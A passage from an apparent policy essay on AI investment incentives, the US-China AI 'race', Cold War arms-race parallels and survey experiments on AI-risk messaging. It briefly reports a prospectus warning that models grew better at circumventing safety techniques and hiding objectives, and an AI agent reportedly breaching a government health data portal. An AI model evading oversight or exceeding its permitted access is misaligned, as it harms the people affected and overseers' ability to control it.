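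So far no developer has held a lead for long. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI figures that Yeni Şafak cites. Even if AGI were already on sale, few employers could reorganise their offices around it in four months.

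Morningstar, an investment research firm, calculates that the price of processing text with AI dropped 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

Developers can still earn a lot in this market. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models handled more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending, so many customers will evidently pay extra for a better model. One Morningstar analyst thinks total spending on AI wouldn't shrink even if prices fell by 90%, provided usage keeps growing at its current pace.

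Graylin argues that the businesses using AI will keep most of the value it creates. He cites a study he co-wrote of 51 companies' AI projects, which found that success depended on how the company organised its work rather than on which model it used. Projects where a person stepped in only for difficult cases had a median productivity gain of 71%, compared with 30% for those where people had to approve the AI's work. These figures are good evidence that the customer's own choices matter, but they don't show how the customer and the developer divided the gains.

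The strongest reply to Graylin is that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improvement the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Nobody can yet rule out such a lead, so the windfall belief is a disputed forecast, though the record of the past two years counts against it.

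Even if investors gave up this belief, developers might not slow down. A developer competing for a single prize could stop once somebody had won it, but one that expects to lose any lead within months has to keep releasing new models indefinitely. Anthropic, for example, depends on its newest models.

### What executives tell investors

Company leaders have justified their spending without mentioning AGI. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, Google's parent company, told analysts on an earnings call that the risk of under-investing in AI was "dramatically greater" than that of over-investing. He said Alphabet could use any excess data centres for its other businesses. This reasoning works for a company with a search engine and a cloud business even if AGI never arrives, but less well for Anthropic, which gets nearly all its revenue from AI.

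Anthropic was more candid about the trade-off between speed and safety in its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, and investors who read it would know that caution might cost them money. According to Yeni Şafak, the company conceded that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less cautious rivals. Wang and Soni report that it also said the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. The company also said it believed the market would reward safe AI.

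An investor who read Anthropic's S-1 would also have seen warnings about risks to the wider public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes warnings that the company's models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company might become less able to measure whether they were aligned. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

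Such warnings are weak evidence of what companies or investors believe. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and many buyers never read a prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger by treating most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. Still, investors can't say the company hid the possibility of catastrophe.

Investors also had reason to think that Anthropic wouldn't stop while its rivals kept going. In June, three days after submitting a draft of the prospectus to regulators, the company argued that the world should keep open the option of a pause. According to Fortune (2026), it would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. An investor who owned shares in all of them might not lose much from such a pause. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown in the United States alone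 to hurt American developers without necessarily sending the lost revenue to Chinese ones.

### How share prices have responded

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a fraction of the cost. Investors feared that if developers could build good models cheaply, they might buy fewer of Nvidia's chips. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in history.

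The companies that buy the most chips reacted differently. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer of 2025. A low-cost rival close behind made a lasting monopoly less likely, which should have weakened the belief in a windfall. Spending rose anyway, which suggests that the companies had other reasons to invest, such as customers who used more AI as it became cheaper.

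Investors' reaction to the pauses of 2026 is harder to judge, because OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange and so have no daily price. Bloomberg reported on 29 September that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. By then OpenAI had paused training twice, and news that it had shelved a model had come out the day before. Investors may not accept the valuation a company seeks, but OpenAI evidently didn't think that caution had ruined its prospects.

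Anthropic's expected valuation fell after it paused some of its riskier work in August, though the pause probably wasn't the main cause. That month several of its backers expected it to list at $2 trillion or more, but by late October its investors expected between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly growth had also slowed from 145% to 45%, and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, had fallen about 7% from its October peak.

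On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as safety required, and said the company would not give in to business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, although American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors may have welcomed the promise or assumed that it would cost them nothing. They haven't yet had to value Anthropic while it holds back a finished model and its rivals release theirs.

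Some analysts told Wang and Soni that no leading developer would slow down, because valuations can change with each release. OpenAI did pause for a few weeks after an accident, but a pause that short is much cheaper than a year's delay, which no developer has tried.

### What interest rates say about AGI

High share prices don't tell us whether investors expect AGI. Nvidia could be valuable because AGI is coming or because businesses want chatbots. Investors who expected AI to kill everyone might even sell their shares and spend the money. Economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish therefore look at interest rates instead, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024). By transformative AI, they mean AI that either causes explosive economic growth or wipes out humanity. Their argument goes like this:

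1. People value an extra dollar more when they are poor than when they are rich.
2. If they expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save for the future and more reason to borrow from it.
3. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save.
4. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise.
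5. Long-term real rates should therefore go up well before transformative AI arrives. If they stay low, investors don't expect it soon.

A standard formula in economics expresses this reasoning:

r = ρ + γg + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of their spending, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, γ equal to 1 and no chance of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If people were certain that growth would be 30%, the rate would be 31%. With growth of 2% and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, the rate would be 8%.

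Real investors are uncertain, so the effect would be smaller. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, spread evenly over the decade. If it arrives, a loan repaid afterwards would be worth almost nothing to them, because they would be either dead or so rich that the money hardly mattered. They would therefore want an annual interest rate about 7 percentage points higher. If they thought the chance was only 10%, they would want about one point more.

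In an earlier version of their argument, from 2023, the three economists concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used similar reasoning to argue that investors considered it improbable. Both conclusions predate most of AI's recent progress, but a newer figure suggests the same. Mowshowitz puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at about 8.5% in October 2026. Lenders who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would want 7 percentage points for that alone, plus their usual return and some compensation for inflation and the risk of default, which would bring the yield well above 8.5%.

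Forecasts of growth are modest too. Graylin cites an April 2026 survey in which economists, AI industry professionals and members of the public predicted American growth of about 2.5% a year until 2030. When asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most work by 2030, the AI experts expected 5.3% a year up to 2050. Growth that slow would raise interest rates by only a few percentage points.

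Low real interest rates suggest that investors aren't confident AGI will arrive soon, but they could still privately worry about it a good deal. Government borrowing and central bank policy can easily move real rates by a percentage point, enough to hide the effect of a 10% chance of transformative AI. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Investors who expect extinction also have little reason to bet on it, since they would have little time to spend their winnings. Still, if bond investors as a group don't expect AGI soon, much of the money for the AI race probably comes from people who don't expect it either.

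### Whether investors need a false belief

Anthropic could justify its valuation without the windfall. The company was worth about $2 trillion when trading opened. If investors want to pay no more than 25 times its yearly profit, it will eventually have to earn $80 billion a year, which is less than 1% of American office workers' total pay. Mowshowitz gives its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter as 11%, or about $7 billion a year, so its profit would have to grow roughly elevenfold. That is ambitious, but Anthropic could achieve it while sharing the market with several rivals.

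Investors could also be wrong about profits. Graylin cites Cisco as a warning. It made equipment for the internet and was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its investors were right that the internet would transform the economy, but its shares lost more than 85% of their value over the next two years and didn't regain their peak until December 2025. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo says AI has so far brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology industry, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). If investors are too optimistic about profits, they are giving developers too much money, and a crash would leave developers with less to spend. Investors can make this mistake about returns without having any view on AGI.

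Investors may fund risky development even if they don't underestimate the danger. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but owe nothing more if the company harms others. Suppose a $100 stake has a 25% chance of becoming worth $1,000 and otherwise becomes worthless. The chance of failure includes a 5% chance of an accident that costs other people $10,000. The stake returns $250 on average, so the investor should buy it, even though other people lose $500 on average. Knowing about the possible accident doesn't change her calculation, because she wouldn't pay for the damage.

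The same applies to extinction. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor could accept the higher figure and still buy shares, because her small purchase hardly affects the chance and she would die whether she owned them or not. She therefore compares only how investments would perform if people survive. Mowshowitz applies this logic to Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

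Better information could still persuade some investors to hold back. People who believe in the windfall may be willing to pay more than anyone else, and a large shareholder such as Google might have enough influence to affect how much risk a developer takes. But most investors need only hope for a large return, and they can leave the worst losses to others. A government could change their calculation by requiring developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If insurers refused to cover a model, the developer would have to wait or make it safer, whatever its shareholders believed about AGI.

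## What policymakers believe about a race with China

Many US officials hesitate to penalize AI developers for haste, for example by making them insure against catastrophe, because they believe the United States is racing China. Some mean a race to build AGI, while others mean competition to sell AI or to use it in factories and armies. China clearly competes in AI, but there is much less evidence that its government is racing to build AGI.

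### How the idea reached Washington

Politicians talked about an AI race years before ChatGPT. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By that November, such talk had worried two Cambridge researchers enough to write *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which considered the dangers of both an actual race and the mere story of one, including careless development and a greater risk of conflict. They accepted that the story partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a few talented researchers and governments were announcing ambitious goals. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argued that talk of an arms race misjudged the risks of AI and added new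 ones.

These early warnings were about AI in general. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, technology analyst Paul Triolo describes how AGI became a concern. In 2021 and 2022, he writes, people in US policy circles worried that anyone might misuse advanced AI. They then came to worry mainly that China might misuse it, and might also gain an unspecified advantage by reaching AGI first. According to Transformer, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt had already called in 2021 for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

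OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and key officials grew more concerned about AGI. According to Transformer, this was when the three beliefs behind a race to AGI became popular in Washington: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that it would bring lasting dominance.

An official will see any delay as dangerous if they believe that AGI is near, that it will arrive suddenly, that the leader will gain a lasting advantage, and that China is trying to get there first. Each of the first three beliefs makes the others more urgent. If AGI were decades away, there would be time to negotiate. If it arrived gradually, a rival a few months behind could keep up. If the leader gained no lasting advantage, finishing second would be tolerable.

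Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage in which he considers it plausible that AI will one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He calls it a fiction that the United States and China are racing towards that point, but he fears that people who believe this could make it come true.

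Officials who believe the United States is in a race with China can favor opposite policies on chips. President Biden's officials tried to keep advanced chips away from China. President Trump's officials also speak of a race, but his AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. The 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" and proposes to win it by removing regulations and spreading American technology abroad.

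### Who promoted it and what they gained

Most of the companies that promoted the idea stood to gain from it. Transformer gives these examples:

| Company | Its argument | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Either America owns AI or China and Russia do | Defense Department contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Scale AI | The country that puts AI to military use fastest wins | A $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022 |
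| Meta | Restricting technologies such as facial recognition would help Chinese competitors (2018) | Fewer rules after the Cambridge Analytica scandal |
| OpenAI | Democratic AI must prevail over China's authoritarian AI | Faster approval of data centres, more government customers and looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic | China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls, which hold back Chinese competitors |

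OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Action Plan and used China to justify every proposal. The AI Now Institute considers the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them support from the US government and potentially from other governments.

But a company can profit from an argument and still believe it. Some of the people who shaped the policy had no AI to sell, and some of those most worried about AI's dangers helped establish the idea of a race. Jason Matheny, one of several officials whom Wired linked to the 2022 chip controls, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the institutes that influenced Biden's officials. (The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder.)

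They reasoned that a democracy with a comfortable lead could be careful and set the terms for everyone else. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would also limit its rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian states could then share the economic benefits if they became democracies, or face a militarily superior alliance. A Chinese official who read the essay would have good reason to want more chips. Amodei may sincerely want this outcome, even though his company would benefit from it.

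### What officials say and what they believe

Members of Congress often say publicly that there is a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". But such statements don't prove that politicians believe China is close to AGI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. Lawfare quotes several lobbyists who opposed state AI laws on the grounds that they would slow America down against China, and these lobbyists may simply have chosen the argument most likely to work.

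Officials' private remarks are better evidence of their beliefs than their public statements. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation its reporters had with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, say that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning the AI race. These accounts suggest that officials do think in terms of a race, but not that they expect AGI soon. A senator might worry a great deal about Chinese drones without ever having thought about AGI. To find out what they expect, a researcher would have to ask legislators in confidence when they think AGI will arrive, whether the first country to build it would stay ahead, and what they think Beijing wants.

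These beliefs can be dangerous whether or not they are true. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses one example, the fear that AGI would let a country destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once. James Fearon, a contributor, thinks this is very unlikely because the attack would be enormously complicated and impossible to rehearse, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, AGI wouldn't allow anyone to invade a nuclear-armed rival safely. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that a government might attack first because it believed its rival was about to gain this ability.

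The contributors also disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when countries must guess what their rivals can do, so a fast and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competition leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which is unlikely between countries that believe the winner will dominate the loser.

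### Whether China is racing to AGI

A country can compete in AI without racing to AGI. It might want its companies to sell more software, its factories to use more robots or its army to have better drones. It is racing to AGI only if it hurries to build AGI for fear that a rival will build it first. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have counted five separate AI races between the United States and China. Most of them have no point at which one side wins. Lawfare makes this point about military AI, which countries can keep improving indefinitely, and adds that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns.

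China's official plans are mostly about competing. In 2017, the government set a target of a 1 trillion yuan AI industry by 2030. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* puts this at about $190 billion in today's money, compared with 2030 market forecasts of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. A government that expected AGI to transform its economy would probably have aimed much higher. More recent statements are similar. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and the AI+ Initiative is about getting businesses to use it.

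In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. The country's leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and there was no sign of a Manhattan Project to build it. The essay predates much of AI's recent progress, and advisers may since have changed their minds.

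Xi Jinping wants China to lead in AI. In October 2018 he told officials that the country must occupy "the high ground" in AI's most important technologies. That is a reason to expect fierce competition, but it doesn't show that he sees AI differently from other important technologies, such as batteries.

A government planning to build AGI in secret would leave it out of its published plans, but it would struggle to hide the project entirely, because it would need to concentrate a large share of the country's scarce chips in a few places. Transformer found no concerted effort by the Chinese government to do this. Beijing also supports companies that release their models for anyone to download. It would be strange to let its best laboratories do this if Beijing believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate all others.

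Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government is. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said they want to build it, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. They have had less money to spend on it than American companies. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree about what to build. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computing, both think true AGI will need a body, which would make larger chatbots the wrong route.

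Low spending might mean that Chinese companies don't want to race, or that they can't. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that American bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never was. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy organisation, quoted him to argue that the bans work. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for laboratories with fewer chips to bet everything on ever larger models. If they are right, American policy could be part of the reason for China's restraint, which might end if the chips became available.

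Chinese developers have kept up partly by learning from American models, which a company can do without trying to be first. The small gap between the two countries' models therefore doesn't show whether Chinese companies are racing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a Chinese company that isn't racing today could decide that it has a chance.

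The researchers who have studied this most closely generally conclude that China isn't racing to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* said in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent" on a race to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* had gone further in 2025, denying that any race to AGI was under way. But those two papers share two authors, and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the Wire China essay and the research behind Transformer's account, so these publications are not all independent judgements.

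The evidence shows that Beijing has not openly committed itself to reaching AGI first, but it can't rule out a secret decision or a change of mind. American officials are right that China wants to lead in AI and that some of its companies want AGI, but any who treat those two facts as proof of a national race to AGI are mistaken.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as a justification. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a series of essays from Cambridge that also warn that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling. A complaint at a 2025 conference in Shanghai hints at how this might happen. A Chinese participant said Trump's Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. If those people lose the argument, American officials who predicted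 a race will seem to have been right.

### The dialogue between the two governments

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They planned to meet by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said they would cover the risks and benefits of "SI". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and wrote "AI" throughout, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

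The difference in wording between Washington and Beijing doesn't show that only Washington is worried about superintelligence. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for the same technology. China's wording is consistent with a government that has no interest in AGI, but also with one that saw no reason to adopt Trump's vocabulary.

The warning channel could still make both countries safer. Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. That has become a practical concern, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. Before the channel can work, each government will have to make its companies report such incidents, and the two governments will then have to agree on how serious an incident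 must be to warrant a warning. McGuire thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the countries allow.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent evidently wants both to beat China on AI and to talk to it. In November he said a US-China dialogue on AI had begun and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Earlier in the year he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

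None of these measures limits how fast anyone develops AI. But each government could learn from the talks whether the other is worried about losing control of AI, which is hard to tell from public speeches. A government that was racing might also join the talks, because it would give up little by talking and could learn something about its rival.

### Two races that outlasted the fear behind them

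Even if American officials became convinced that China wasn't racing to AGI, developers might not slow down. The United States has twice kept building a weapon after learning it had overestimated its rival.

Scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an intelligence team that followed the Allied armies through Europe, captured the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to building one. The Manhattan Project continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. American scientists tested the first bomb on 16 July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

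By the time the fear of Germany ended, American leaders had other reasons to want the bomb. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use it against Japan. The project employed more than 120,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if it failed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but almost none of his colleagues followed him.

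Fears of a "missile gap" began with the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In June 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for these missiles. That September, partly because of spy satellite photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The United States was already ahead, but it kept building more missiles.

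Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, explained in 1967 that he had not known in 1961 how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, so he had prepared for a large number. Domestic politics mattered too. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara told Kennedy that 950 missiles was the smallest number he could propose to Congress without being "murdered". The satellite photographs may have helped limit the American build-up, because the Air Force had wanted thousands of missiles and didn't get them. But the Soviet Union responded with its own build-up, and by 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, creating the gap Kennedy had warned about.

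In both cases, fear of a rival helped to start or enlarge a programme that people later continued for other reasons. AI developers already have such reasons. If Congress decided that China had no interest in AGI, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers and investors.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. The US government paid for the bomb and the missiles and could have cancelled either, but private companies decide when to train a new AI model. Officials' beliefs about China affect AI mainly through regulation and chip exports. A senator who stopped believing in the race might support safety tests she had opposed. If enough of her colleagues agreed, those tests would slow every American developer at once, so correcting her belief could achieve more than correcting a general's did in 1961.

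The two rivals were also much further behind than China is now. Germany had no serious bomb programme by late 1944, while Chinese companies sell models that are only months behind the best American ones. Learning the truth about China would therefore reassure American officials less than the truth about those rivals would have.

Officials would find AI capabilities harder to assess than missile forces, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not what an AI model can do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government-led AGI project could take catastrophic risks if its leaders wrongly believed they were in a close race. It recommends that the project track how much electricity Chinese data centres use, how many chips smugglers bring in and what the most important researchers are doing. These would be good evidence of a crash programme, but much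 weaker evidence of how close it was to succeeding.

The precedents also don't show what would happen if officials changed their minds about AGI itself. Goudsmit's discovery made the bomb less urgent without changing how powerful it was, and nobody expected a missile to pursue its own goals. Two famous cases can't show how often better intelligence slows an arms race, because programmes that governments quietly drop are easier to forget.

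People in Washington can interpret the same news about China differently, as their reactions to DeepSeek's model in January 2025 showed. Sacks said the model proved that the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Several analysts saw it as a reason to tighten export controls instead of speeding up American development. If evidence showed that China was far behind, some officials would probably conclude that American developers could take more time over safety, and others that the chip controls were working and the United States should try to extend its lead.

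## What experiments show about correcting beliefs

People can learn the same fact and still want opposite things done about it, as Washington's reactions to DeepSeek's model showed. Several studies have found that warning people about AI raises their estimates of the danger soon afterwards, usually by a modest amount. None has shown that those people then voted, bought or invested differently.

### How to read a survey experiment

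In a survey experiment, researchers divide people into groups at random, show the groups different messages and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages probably caused the difference.

The amount that chance can explain depends on how many people take part. Suppose a share p of people agree with a statement, and the two groups contain n₁ and n₂ people. By convention, researchers treat a difference between the groups as real if it is larger than

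1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

With 1,000 people in each group and about half of them agreeing, a difference between the groups must be at least 4.4 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If 52% of those who saw a message support a pause in AI development and 49% of the others do, the message may have had no effect. The threshold is 8.8 points with 250 people in each group, and almost 20 points with 50.

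Even when a message does nothing, chance produces a difference above the threshold one time in 20, so a researcher who compares enough answers will find some apparent effects by luck. To guard against this, many researchers preregister their studies, meaning they publish their predictions and planned analysis in advance.

What the comparison group reads also matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a test in which AI experts were randomly assigned one of four passages. Three contained arguments about dangerous technology, including one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The comparison group read the fourth, a Wired article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If that group had read nothing, the arguments might have seemed to work only because they made people think about AI for a few minutes.

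Before-and-after studies are cheaper but less reliable. They question the same people before and after they receive a message, and have no comparison group. People may give a higher number the second time because they have guessed what the researchers hope to see, or because they can't remember their first answer.

### Warnings and estimates of the danger

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a study of a Harvard event held in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if nobody did much to impede its developers.

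About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. They chose among seven ranges, so the rise in their median estimate from 50% to 70% was a move of one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by only about 6 points, to 57%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer as before.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds might have been more inclined to say they had known little.

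These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023. Some may also have felt they ought to report more concern after listening to Soares, who co-wrote the study. The event is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of people who are already interested, but little can be inferred from it about anyone else.

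The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, tested shorter messages on people recruited online. Its *Paper summary* describes the first study, in which 500 American and Dutch participants read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would end humanity within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a bigger effect than articles.

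In April 2023 the group repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven news items, as described in Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* produced the largest rise.

The Observatory also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction, and counted how many newly mentioned AI or moved it up their list. After an item from The Economist, 52% did so, compared with about 30% after items from Fox News. The group suggested that people respond more to outlets they trust. Only 50 people saw each item, so chance could explain most of the gaps between outlets. People who have just read about AI killing everyone are also likely to mention AI when asked about extinction, whether or not the article convinced them.

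A poll by AI Impacts, a research group, shows why a comparison message is useful. In the poll, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each person received one of eleven supposed arguments that AI threatens humanity. One was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated the decoy the third most compelling, and two of the real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates of the danger. People's opinions of an argument are evidently a poor guide to whether it has persuaded them.

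In the main round of 500 people, roughly 100 (20%) raised their estimates, 75 (15%) lowered them and the rest didn't change theirs. Chance could just about explain that gap. The arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3%, far less than the Observatory's articles and videos did. A longer or more vivid message may work better, but part of the larger rise may also come from people trying to give the expected answer.

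In its first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. It calls the poll "small and scrappy", and people in different rounds may have differed in other ways. Still, anyone who warns the public about AI can expect opponents to reply, and most message tests don't include those replies. The Harvard audience did hear counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them.

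The most effective arguments in the poll were about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, such as people making catastrophic tools. The least effective argument was that experts are worried. That argument gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, and a reader of the post suggested that this figure had reassured people. Half of the participants had started with estimates of 11% or more, so the experts may have sounded less worried than those participants already were.

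All these studies measured persuasion about a disputed forecast. To test whether false beliefs can be corrected, a study would need a question with a known answer, such as whether engineers write a model's behaviour line by line.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. It reports three preregistered experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a comparison group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

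The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The researchers found no consistent sign that the headlines made people less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw the headlines expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

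The adjustment mattered because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them had been false, three or four would probably have passed the usual significance test by chance.

People in the experiments thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, whatever headlines they saw. This is evidence against the complaint that warnings of extinction make the public forget about bias and job losses. The experiments didn't test the effect of years of such headlines, or whether officials and funders get distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the latter point. AI Now's complaint that talk of AGI changes whom officials treat as experts could be right even if individual readers can worry about both present harms and catastrophes.

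### Messages about a race with China

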